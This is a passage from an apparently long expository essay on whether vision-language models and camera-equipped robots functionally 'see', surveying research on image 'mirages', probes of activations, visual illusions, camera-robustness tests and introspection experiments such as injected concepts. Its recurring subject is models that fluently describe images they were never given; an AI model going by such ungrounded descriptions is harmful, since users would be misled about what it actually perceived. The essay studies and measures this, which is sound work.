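They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told that the image is missing, but also exploits hidden patterns in the test when it proceeds as if an image were there. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that mentioning a missing image makes the question less like those in the model's training data, and so makes remembered patterns harder to use. They found that merely naming the test in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, so small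 changes in wording can affect results.

Anton's syndrome, a human condition, looks similar. It usually follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. Patients are blind but insist that they can see, and may describe a doctor's clothes in detail or blame poor light when they bump into a chair. Blindsight is roughly the reverse, since D.B. responded correctly to things he said he couldn't see. In both Anton's syndrome and mirages, fluent descriptions continue without any visual input, and it's impossible to tell from their style that the input is missing.

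The model differs from the patient, however, in that its visual pathway is intact. Her visual system no longer works, so she would describe the room just as badly with the lights on. GPT-5.1's answers on the filtered MMMU-Pro questions improved greatly when the pictures were included. The model lacks a reliable way to detect that an image is missing. When told that one is missing, it at least changes how it answers, whereas these patients typically go on denying their blindness.

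### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the right answer A, given a question Q and an image V. The best possible model that ignores the image does worse than the best model overall by

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

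Here H stands for entropy, which measures the uncertainty about the answer, and I stands for the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the question is always about the colour of a mug, nine mugs in ten are red, the rest are blue, and the image always shows the answer. Without the image, the uncertainty is about 0.47 bits per question, and the image removes all of it. If half the mugs were blue, the image would remove a full bit. Training therefore rewards a model less for using the image when the answers are easier to predict without it.

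Ordinary training data also contain no questions whose image is missing or wrong, so the model isn't taught how to answer them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had the kind of image that usually goes with the question.

The researchers tested ten openly available models with each question's correct image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For a robot, this is more realistic than sending no image, since a covered lens still delivers a black picture and a frozen camera delivers an old one. The unmodified models produced mirages for 45 to 88% of the black or wrong images. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the correct image and to decline to answer when the image was black or wrong, and the rates fell to 3 to 18%.

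The new training eliminated mirages for black images. Most of the remaining mirages involved an incorrect image from the relevant field, which for our robot would be yesterday's picture of the same counter. Some models also became too reluctant to answer. Across four training runs, one model wrongly declined to answer for 3.5 to 25% of proper images. Still, the experiment shows that mirages aren't inevitable in this kind of network, and that a robot's makers can greatly reduce them by training it for camera failures.

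### Signs of a mirage inside the network

A model may also give an answer that doesn't depend on the image even when an image is present, and we can't tell this from the answer's wording alone. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They trained simple classifiers called probes to predict from these numbers whether an answer was a mirage.

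To train a probe, the researchers first had to decide which answers to call mirages. They asked each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer both times in similar words, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They also rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where answers to different phrasings, given the same image, received different labels. Comparing these pairs made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

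In two open models, simple probes trained on such pairs reached up to 75% and 72% accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing would give 50%. These probes used the state that each layer passes to the next. Probes that used the output of the attention step reached up to 75% and 81%. A classifier that used only the wording of the answers generally did worse. Another kind of probe, given the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached up to 97%. This is less surprising because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

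The labels may also be wrong. If a robot expects a red mug and there is one, it may say "red mug" whether the lens is covered or clear. Its answer with the lens clear would then be labeled mirage-like, even if the robot had read it off the image. Matching answers show that the model didn't need the image for that answer, but it may still have used it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, as when it says "red" because people usually ask for the red mug. In the other, it forms internal states like those a real picture would produce, and answers from these. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions say little about the scan. If they are right, cleaning up the questions could prevent the first kind but not the second, which would be closer to a hallucination. They present this as a hypothesis,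 since their results are correlations and they haven't altered the activations to see whether the answers change.

### Changing what the picture shows

An experimenter can avoid the oddity of a missing image by supplying a good image and changing one thing in it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 classic visual illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often say correctly that the discs are equal, which might suggest that they see more accurately than we do. The researchers then made the discs unequal but kept the surrounding circles.

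For comparison, they made control pictures with the same discs but no surrounding circles. They asked each question in opposite forms, such as whether the discs were the same and whether they were different, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got both right. To compare the effect of the change in the two sets of pictures, they calculated

R = (drop in accuracy on illusions) / (drop in accuracy on controls)

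For GPT-5, this is (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24), or 1.97. Four of the 15 models illustrate the range of results, in percent correct:

| | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
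| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 averaged 48% on the illusions. A program that answered "the same" for every picture would have averaged 50%, so GPT-5's answers carried very little information about the discs. It scored much better on the altered controls, which suggests that it could detect a difference in size when nothing in the picture looked familiar. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrode the image in GPT-5, while memory and image competed in Claude Opus 4.1. They attribute the smallest Qwen model's failures to weak visual processing, since it did badly with or without the illusion.

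The image still had some effect on GPT-5's answer, because the model had to recognise the arrangement of circles to recall the standard reply about the Ebbinghaus illusion. It seems to have perceived the kind of picture and then answered from memory about the sizes. Xie and Alanwar found something similar with purple bananas, where naming the fruit made models less likely to report its actual colour. In the kitchen, a robot might recognise a counter where it had often seen a red mug, and say "red mug" when somebody had put an orange one there.

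Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points for the altered pictures but fell by 84 for the originals. The researchers take the rise as evidence that memory had suppressed a visual ability. But the same pattern would appear if the model had only switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different", so these figures don't show whether it had started using the pictures. Illusions are also an extreme case, because few pictures have such well-known captions.

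Simple drawings with no familiar content avoid the influence of captions. According to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), the benchmark BlindTest includes counting where lines cross, naming a circled letter and following a coloured path on a metro-style map. The paper that introduced it, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), reports that models averaged 86.70% at telling whether two circles touched or overlapped. GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap between the circles was as wide as a circle's radius. A blind guesser would average 50%, so "blind" was too strong a word, but the models missed things that any sighted person would notice. These scores are for models from 2024 and shouldn't be taken to describe later ones.

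### What the encoder contains and the model leaves out

When a model misses the gap between two circles, its vision encoder may not have captured the gap, or its language model may have failed to use what the encoder captured. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with answers read directly from their vision encoders. One task was to find the point in a second picture that corresponded to a marked point in the first. On tasks like this, the models did far worse than their encoders and often scored near chance.

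*Hidden in plain sight* then tests three explanations. The researchers could still read out the visual information at later layers of the model, so it hadn't faded. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. When they retrained the encoder, the projection and the language model separately, retraining the language model improved the results most. They conclude that the language model was the bottleneck, and add that its multiple-choice answers partly reflected what it would have answered without the image.

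*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the image vectors inside a language model can support dividing a picture into objects and matching points between pictures, even though such models do badly on tests that need these abilities. Liu (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy in several families of models, without training, by highlighting the parts of the image that their deeper layers had marked as evidence. But the language model can also make up for a weak visual signal. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, reduced the contextual information in the image vectors and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance.

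*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do best when they can name what they have to find. If so, a kitchen robot would find a mug more easily than an oddly shaped chip in the mug's rim. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, tested this with two pictures of the same four shapes in different positions. The model had to say which shape in the second picture matched a marked shape in the first. With nameless squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But a probe given only the activations from which the model produces its answer reached 64%. The gap was nearly the same for shapes with ordinary names, which suggests that a lack of names didn't cause it.

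When Zhang removed the signal that the probe had detected, or made it several times stronger, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. An outside observer could read the information, but the model's answer didn't depend on it. On the functional view, perception requires more than this, so the result doesn't show that the model saw the match and failed to report it. A camera that only stores its images doesn't perceive them either, for the same reason.

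The result differed for matching parts of objects in photographs, such as corresponding points on two animals of the same kind. The probe did no better than the model itself on this task, but a readout taken directly from the relevant image regions did considerably better than the probe. The information was present in the image vectors but never reached the point where the model chose its answer. Zhang traced the comparison to between 16 and 32 attention heads, depending on the model. Training only these heads, which contain about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on this task by 25 to 28 points. So at least part of the failure lay in connecting visual information to the answer.

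### Moving only the camera

If someone moves the camera, every part of the image may change while the mug stays where it is. A robot with perceptual constancy, which Burge takes to distinguish perception from mere registration, should still represent the mug's actual size and place. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran such a test on vision-language-action models. They took LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed one thing at a time, including the position, direction and field of view of the camera that watches the scene from outside. The percentage of tasks completed fell sharply in most models:

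| Model | Usual camera view | Changed camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1 | 59.7 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 |

The wrist camera made a large difference, but this isn't evidence of constancy. The researchers moved only the outside camera, so a robot with a wrist camera could rely on its familiar view from the wrist and had less need to cope with the unfamiliar one.

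These models depended on their cameras. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still completed between 43 and 67% of the tasks. The models often ignored their instructions, however. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", the models tended to carry out the original task, and success dropped almost to zero.

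A chatbot that describes an absent picture has no image to respond to, whereas the arm that reaches for the soup whatever anyone asks does respond to its images, but rigidly. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a new place. Fei and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised where the target usually was. A robot that had done this would reach for the place where a mug used to be, even after someone had slid the mug along the counter.

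The camera results are harder to interpret, because a failed grasp needn't mean that the robot misperceived the object. Suppose the camera is one metre from the mug and someone turns it by 10 degrees. If the network still uses the old direction, it will place the mug about 18 centimetres (1 m × tan 10°) to one side, and the arm will miss. Yet the network might have represented the mug's size, shape and direction from the camera accurately, and been wrong only about where the camera was pointing. People wearing distorting goggles make similar errors at first, even though they can still see.

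*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Its model describes movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates, and it completed 69.7% of the tasks under changed cameras. But poor coordinates can't explain everything, and later models still had difficulty with new viewpoints. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all types of change in LIBERO-Plus but only 60.9% when the camera moved, compared with about 76% for its best competitor. An overall score can hide this weakness because only 1,599 of the 10,030 test cases change the camera, according to *DIVA* (2026).

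Training with more than one view helps a great deal. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model trained with one camera position completed 16.8% of the tasks under changed cameras. Training on pairs of images that showed the same situation from different positions raised this to 79.8%, and also training the model to choose consistent actions for both images raised it to 87.2%. That last step amounts to training for constancy, since it teaches the network to respond alike to different signals from the same scene. The comparison with other models is unequal, because the usual rule for LIBERO-Plus allows training only on the standard demonstrations. Testing the model from camera positions well outside its training range would help show whether it had learned something general about viewpoint.

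### Inventing on one occasion and seeing on another

A model that describes images it hasn't been given may still see when it is given one. A robot might read the image in 70% of trials and say "red mug" regardless of the image in the other 30%. It would then say "red mug" in every trial with a red mug and in 30% of those without one, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. When it does read the image, it may fully satisfy Lewis's condition, like the wearer of his prosthetic eye with the loose wire. The likelihood ratio is an average over all trials, so we can't use it to identify the trials in which the robot read the image.

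Experimenters can't rerun a person's last few seconds, but with a robot they can test whether a single sentence depended on the image. They can store the request, the image and the random numbers that the program used to choose its words, then run the same network again with only the image changed. An image of the same counter without the mug is a better replacement than a black frame, because only the mug differs. If the robot said "red mug" the first time and "an empty counter" the second, the mug made a difference to what it said on that occasion.

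A robot could make such comparisons before it speaks. Asadi and colleagues mention a companion study of a system for interpreting heart images, in which a supervising program compared each component's answers with its answers to altered inputs and its answers without images. This reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual components still produced mirages. A kitchen robot with a similar check could withhold "I see a red mug" whenever it would say the same about an empty counter, but it would have to run its model more than once.

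If the robot's description stays the same when the image changes, a separate action model may still have registered the change and stopped the arm. Comparing descriptions tests only whether the robot's words depend on its camera, so an experimenter who wants to know whether the robot saw anything also has to check its movements.

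## What a first-person report of seeing shows

An experimenter can test whether the words "red mug" depend on the camera by swapping the image. But a speaker who says "I see a red mug" claims both that there is a red mug and that they are seeing it. If the robot says this with its lens covered, because someone told it about the mug, the first claim is true and the second is false. If it says this while looking at a red sugar bowl instead, the first claim is false, but the robot may well be seeing something.

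The second claim is about the robot, so ideally it would be an introspective report, a statement about one's own inner state that is caused by that state. But "red mug" could come from the image while "I see" comes only from the way people usually begin such sentences. The sentence would then be good evidence about what is on the counter but almost no evidence about the robot.

### Shakey's three answers

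Daniel Dennett discussed a robot's reports about its own vision in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). His example was Shakey, a box on wheels with a television camera. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built it in the late 1960s. A computer linked to it by radio found the boundaries between light and dark in each image, turned them into a line drawing and classified the corners. A Y-shaped corner, for instance, indicated a box rather than a pyramid.

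The real Shakey could produce only a few stock phrases. Dennett imagines giving it a larger vocabulary and asking how it tells boxes from pyramids. It might answer that it scans long strings of 0s and 1s from its camera for certain patterns. It could instead say that it draws lines around the edges of things in its mind's eye and then looks at the corners. Or it might say that it doesn't know, and that some things just look boxy.

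Dennett thinks each answer is true in its way, because they all describe the same process at different levels of detail. Which one Shakey gives depends on how much access its designers allow its speech program to its visual processing. The second answer is the easiest to take too literally. Visitors could watch the line drawings on a monitor, but Shakey didn't use the monitor and would have worked the same with it unplugged. If Shakey spoke of its mind's eye, it would be describing a real process that involved no inner picture.

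Dennett's method of heterophenomenology treats first-person reports as data. A researcher records what the subject says and interprets it as an account of how things seem to the subject. A theory then has to explain why the subject gives that account, but the researcher doesn't assume that it accurately describes what goes on inside the subject. Dennett compares this to an anthropologist who records a people's beliefs about a forest god without sharing or ridiculing them. The method applies in the same way to a person, a robot or a being that feels nothing.

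Chalmers objects that explaining why people report experiences doesn't explain the experiences, even if the reports are never wrong. This objection matters for the phenomenal sense of "see", but less for the functional sense, where we want to know which states produced the words. A complete explanation of the report would include those states.

People also make mistakes about their own vision, so the rule isn't especially strict on robots. Clark (2002), in *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, describes an experiment in which people read a page on a screen while a device tracked their eyes. The computer displayed real text only in a window about 18 characters wide, which moved with their gaze, and filled the rest of the page with junk text. The readers reported seeing an ordinary, stable page. In another experiment, while a stranger was asking a passer-by for directions, two people carried a door between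 them and a different stranger took the first one's place. Only half of the passers-by noticed the change.

Clark thinks people's mistake is in the theory they build on how things look to them, for example that the brain keeps a detailed copy of the whole scene. He doesn't conclude that they are wrong about how things look. By the same reasoning, the kitchen robot could be unreliable about how its vision works and still be right that it sees the mug.

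### Knowing which sense is at work

Shakey's third answer, that some things just look boxy, resembles what people say. In 1996 Chalmers explained why a perceiving machine might talk like this. Suppose the machine reports a red tricycle, and someone asks how it knows. If its speech system has access to the result of its visual processing but not to the steps, the machine will probably answer that it just sees the tricycle.

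In *Access and Qualia* (2000), Andy Clark imagines a machine that knows there is a tricycle and also knows, without having to work it out, that it learned this by sight and not by touch. Such a machine has access to the modality, or sense, that it is using. It would naturally say that it sees, and it would treat seeing and touching as different in a way it couldn't analyse further. Clark argues that there is at least one kind of case where, given the facts about access, we can't conceive of experience being absent.

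*Perceptual consciousness, access to modality and skill theories* replies that this gives too much weight to modality. It agrees that treating perception as a skill could explain what perceiving feels like, but holds that the skill gives access to perceptual properties in general, so that knowing one is using one's eyes matters no more than having access to the mug's colour or the curve of its rim.

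Someone who doubts that access guarantees experience can still use half of Clark's argument. If a robot says "I see" because it has information about which sense it is using, that is an introspective report in the functional sense. The question is then whether existing robots have that information and whether it affects what they say.

A language model that receives image vectors has a basis for telling that part of its input is an image, because those vectors occupy their own positions in the input and usually differ systematically from word vectors. In a caption pipeline, the language model has at most a text label such as "Scene:", which anyone could have typed. PaLM-E's "I see" was not a report of anything, because the phrase was part of its template.

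### Words learned from people who could see

The main reason to distrust a robot's report "I see a mug" is that its language model learned the phrase from human text. Most people who wrote those words had seen a mug, and a model that predicts text well will produce them wherever a sighted person might have. It can do this without seeing anything, as it does when it describes an image nobody has sent.

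Later training also shapes what a model says about itself. In July 2025, Schubert asked Google's Gemini whether it could see or hear, and it replied that it had no sensors such as cameras or microphones. He calls this "objective self-awareness", the ability of a system to describe itself accurately as an object. One of Gemini's developers could have given the same answer in the third person. According to Schubert, this ability comes from deliberate engineering and further training, and doesn't arise automatically from learning to predict web text.

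A robot's denial that it sees is therefore no more trustworthy than a claim that it does. If customers found "I see" unsettling, a company could train its kitchen robot to say "my camera detects a red mug" instead, without changing how the robot finds the mug.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2024) turn this worry into a general argument. The viceroy butterfly has wings like those of the monarch, which birds have learned to avoid because it tastes bad. Schwitzgebel and Pober call the viceroy a mimic because it has a superficial feature that exists due to its resemblance to another species' feature, which some audience treats as a sign of something underneath. Language models produce humanlike sentences because their makers trained them on human speech, and in people such sentences are a sign of a conscious mind. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that we can't infer consciousness from the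 resemblance, since the mimicry would explain it whether or not the machine was conscious.

They don't conclude that the machine lacks consciousness. Viceroys also taste bad to birds, so a mimic can have the feature its appearance suggests. But researchers learned this by feeding the butterflies to birds, not by studying the wings more closely.

We can test independently whether a robot sees in the functional sense by changing the scene and observing what the robot says and does. The mimicry argument is therefore much less damaging here than it is for consciousness, where nobody agrees on an independent test. The argument still means that the words "I see" shouldn't count as evidence on their own.

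Schubert complicates the idea of mimicry with the case of Bob, who is deaf and wears glasses that put sounds into words, as Alice's do with sights. When Bob says things like "that's a noisy motorbike", he needn't be pretending, since he may regard the glasses as ears of a sort. He would have to admit to having no sensations of sound only if someone who knew he was deaf asked whether he was really perceiving sounds. The kitchen robot could likewise use "see" for whatever it learns through its camera. To find out whether it does, we would have to ask it to contrast seeing with other ways of learning things.

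### A text-only model told to "see"

*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) gives a reason for caution about checking the report by looking inside the network for states like those of a vision system. The researchers used Qwen3, a family of language models trained only on text, and gave it 1,024 captions of pictures from Wikipedia without the pictures. Before each caption they put a cue to imagine seeing it, a cue to imagine hearing it, or no cue. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its activations over that text.

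They compared these averages with the output of DINOv2, a vision encoder that had learned only from images and received the actual pictures. The numbers in two such networks aren't directly comparable, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods. For each item i, they listed its k nearest neighbours in the language model, N(i), and in the vision encoder, N′(i), and calculated

alignment = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

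where n is the number of items. If the two networks shared 2 of the 10 nearest neighbours on average, the alignment would be 0.2.

The "see" cue raised the largest model's alignment with the vision encoder and lowered its alignment with an encoder for sounds. The "hear" cue did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the "see" cue, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's neighbours became other plates of food, which also look more alike.

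Wang and colleagues checked that visual vocabulary alone didn't produce the effect. Alignment fell when they rewrote the continuations without sensory words, but it also fell when they added ten random visual words to the captions. The cue didn't raise alignment when they measured the activations before the model wrote anything, so the effect depends on the text the model generates. In a separate test, a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 on 2,334 questions.

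Despite the paper's title, nothing here perceives a picture in the functional sense, because the picture affects the language model only through its caption. The process is closer to imagining a scene from a description. Telling the kitchen robot to "imagine the mug" might also make its language model organise what it knows more visually. Vision-like activations therefore can't confirm a report of "I see" unless the image caused them. In some cases, the word "see" might itself produce the activations that seem to support the report.

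### Experiments on introspection

Other researchers have asked whether language models can report on their inner states, and they disagree about what should count. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025) suggest that a report is introspective, in a minimal sense, if the state it describes helps cause it in the right way. Their example is a model that correctly infers its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, from a sentence it has just written. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) object that any reader of the sentence could make the same inference. They require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its own state more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort or less.

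In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested language models for privileged access. They trained one model to predict facts about its own behaviour, such as the second letter of the answer it would give to a question. They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on that record, the second model should do equally well. But Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as those with longer answers. These models are old, and predicting what one would say is quite different from reporting what one sees.

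In a later study, Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) looked for the same advantage in 21 open models and didn't find it. They asked the models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded how a model's activations changed when the text was about a given concept, then added that pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to identify the injected thought and report noticing it before writing the word, so that it couldn't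 rely on reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported a thought when he hadn't injected one.

These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a model reports an injected thought in 20% of trials where one was injected and in 1% of trials where none was. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.01, or 20, while its "no" has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81, which is very weak evidence that no thought was injected. If reports of seeing behaved the same way, we could give some weight to a robot that said it saw the mug, but very little to one that said it didn't.

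Two of Lindsey's other findings are more relevant to seeing. In one experiment, he injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. The better models could repeat the sentence correctly and also name the concept, so to some extent they kept an inner state separate from what they had read. But when he injected "dust" in one trial, the model answered, "There's something here, a tiny speck", describing a state related to dust as if it were a thing in front of it. A kitchen robot that made this mistake would report seeing a mug when it had only been processing the idea of one.

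Later work suggests that the ability is real but narrow. Hahami and colleagues (2025) got the same 20% from a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the prompt or offered a choice of concepts. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, getting up to 70% correct where guessing would get 25%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could often tell that something had happened but not what it was, and in those cases tended to name common objects such as apples.

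All these experiments used text. In a model with vision, Zhang's probe found a match for nameless shapes, but the match had no effect on the answer, so the model couldn't have reported it. A researcher could extend Lindsey's method to vision by showing the robot a bare counter and adding the pattern for "mug" at either the image positions or the positions of the request. If the robot said it saw a mug in the first case and was thinking of one in the second, its use of "see" would depend on where the state arose. The report of seeing a mug would be false, but it would still give information about the robot's internal state.

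### A robot that had to work out what it was

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked a model in a real robot to describe itself. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser rangefinder, wheel encoders and an accelerometer. Separate software drove the robot around a room. The prompt avoided words that would give the answer away, for example by calling sensors "sources of information". At each step, the model received the latest readings and its own earlier guesses, and had to say what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5.

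The model first guessed that it was a "static sensing unit", which scored 0. Its scores for identifying itself averaged 3.27 over 657 observations, and it settled on descriptions such as a mobile indoor robot that avoids obstacles. The researchers then repeated the experiment, removing one input each time. Without the camera, the average fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as an inspection drone hovering in place. Removing any of the other sensors made little difference. Without the record of its earlier guesses, its scores jumped between 0 and 5.

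The camera clearly affected what the model said about itself. But the researchers asked it what it was, not whether it could see, and they don't report whether it noticed that the camera had gone. The drone answer suggests that it made up a plausible story when it lacked the camera's input. The marking also seems generous. The model put the robot's length at 240 millimetres when it was 541, and its errors for the three dimensions ranged from 41 to 56%, yet its answers about size averaged 3.14 out of 5.

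In *Embodied Artificial Cognition*, the master's thesis on the same work, Dellibarda Varela (2025) concludes that such systems show emergent self-awareness. The paper claims only self-recognition, which it treats as a first step. Even that may suggest more than the experiment can support, because a second copy of Gemini on an office computer, given the same images and figures, could have written "this is a wheeled robot" just as well. To show privileged access, the model in the robot would have to do better than such an outside reader, as Llama did in Binder's experiment. The study does establish that a robot's first-person statements can be inferences from its sensor data. "I see a red mug" could also be an inference, if the model worked out from the presence of an image that it must be seeing.

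### Acting on a shape without being able to report it

A report can also leave out some of what the system sees. The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied a woman known as D.F., who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Brain damage left her unable to recognise objects by their shape, though she could still see colours and textures. In one experiment, they showed her a disc with a slot in it, turned to different angles. She did badly when they asked her to show the slot's angle by turning a card in her hand, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as she reached.

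Similarly, she couldn't show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but when she reached to pick it up, her grip opened to suit its width. If she had to wait two seconds after the block disappeared and then pretend to pick it up, her grip no longer matched its width.

Milner and Goodale explain this with two visual pathways, a lower one in the brain that supports recognising and describing things and an upper one that guides movement from moment to moment. D.F.'s damage was mainly to the lower pathway. Thomas Schenk (2012) questioned this explanation after finding that D.F.'s grip became less accurate when she couldn't touch the real block at the end of each reach. Other researchers have disputed his conclusion, but her success in posting the card still shows that her reports left out something about the slot that she could use to guide her hand.

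Schubert mentions the card and the slot as an example of blindsight, but D.F., unlike a patient such as D.B., wasn't blind in part of her visual field. She could truthfully say that she saw something red or shiny in front of her, though she couldn't report its shape. The question "Do you see it?" was too coarse for her and may also be too coarse for a robot.

A robot in which one model talks and another steers is a fairly close comparison. Engineers could run the card test by asking the talking model which way a mug's handle points and recording how the gripper turns as it closes on the handle. If the spoken answers were right in 60% of trials and the gripper turned correctly in 95%, the robot as a whole would have information about the handle that its reports often lack.

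The robot differs from D.F. in two ways. D.F.'s two pathways developed together in one brain and exchange signals in many places, while the robot's two models may be connected only by a line of text. In D.F.'s case, the same person posted the card and answered the question, but when the robot's talking model outputs "I", it isn't obvious that the word includes the model that moves the gripper.

Clark uses the two-pathway theory to argue that conscious visual experience serves knowing and reasoning about the world, and is only indirectly connected to the fine control of movement. If he is right about people, the robot's best counterpart to what a person means by "I see" would be a state of the talking model. D.F.'s success at posting a card through the slot would then be a reason not to call every visually guided movement seeing. A functionalist about perception could disagree and call her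 hand's use of the slot's angle a limited kind of perception, since information from the slot guided her action.

### Seeing it, being told of it and remembering it

If "I see" reports a state, the robot should say it when a mug is in view and use other words when it isn't. Source monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to tell where one's information came from. We can test it by checking whether the robot distinguishes between seeing the mug, being told about it and remembering it.

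The conversation has to be the same in every trial. If someone mentioned the mug in only one trial, anyone could identify that trial by reading the conversation, so the test would prove little. Suppose a person always says, "There's a mug, a kettle and a sponge on the counter." One of these objects is in view, another was in view a minute ago but is now under a tea towel, and the third has been behind a box from the start. The tester then asks the robot which object it sees, which it remembers seeing and which it only heard about.

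There are six ways to assign the three objects to the three roles, and the tester uses them equally often. Someone who read only the conversation would get all three right in one trial out of six, or 17%. A robot that got them right in 90% of trials would have to be using its images. A robot that said it saw all three objects would be using "see" to mean roughly "there is".

As with the wheeled robot, a second copy of the model could receive the stored images along with the conversation, and might then do as well as the robot. That result would count against privileged access in the sense of Song and colleagues. It wouldn't matter much for the functional question, because the robot would still be using "see" for what its camera is delivering now. To find out whether the robot's use of the word depends on its own state, the tester could combine the questions with injected patterns, which an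 outsider with only the images would know nothing about.

Telling seeing from remembering is the harder part for a language model, since the vectors from an earlier image may still be in its input, next to those from the latest one. *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of "corporality" and "alerting capacity"* (O'Regan, Myin and Noë, 2005) describes two properties that sensing has and thinking lacks. Corporality means that moving the body changes the input, and alerting capacity means that a sudden change in the input draws attention. The paper uses these properties to explain why sensing has a feel, but a robot could use them to check whether it is seeing something or remembering it. If the robot turns its camera, a mug in view moves across the image, while a remembered one doesn't. If someone takes the mug away while the robot is talking about something else, the robot should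 react if it was seeing the mug.

The tester can therefore freeze the image mid-trial, much as in the test with yesterday's picture of the counter, and ask again. A robot that looked around and then changed "I see a mug" to "I saw a mug" would be using "see" much as people do.

The robot could fail the test and still see. Daniela O'Neill and Alison Gopnik (1991) let young children find out what was inside a toy tunnel by looking, by feeling or by being told. The three-year-olds could say what was in the tunnel, but they often couldn't say how they had found out. Those who had looked had seen what was inside, even if they couldn't say that was how they knew.
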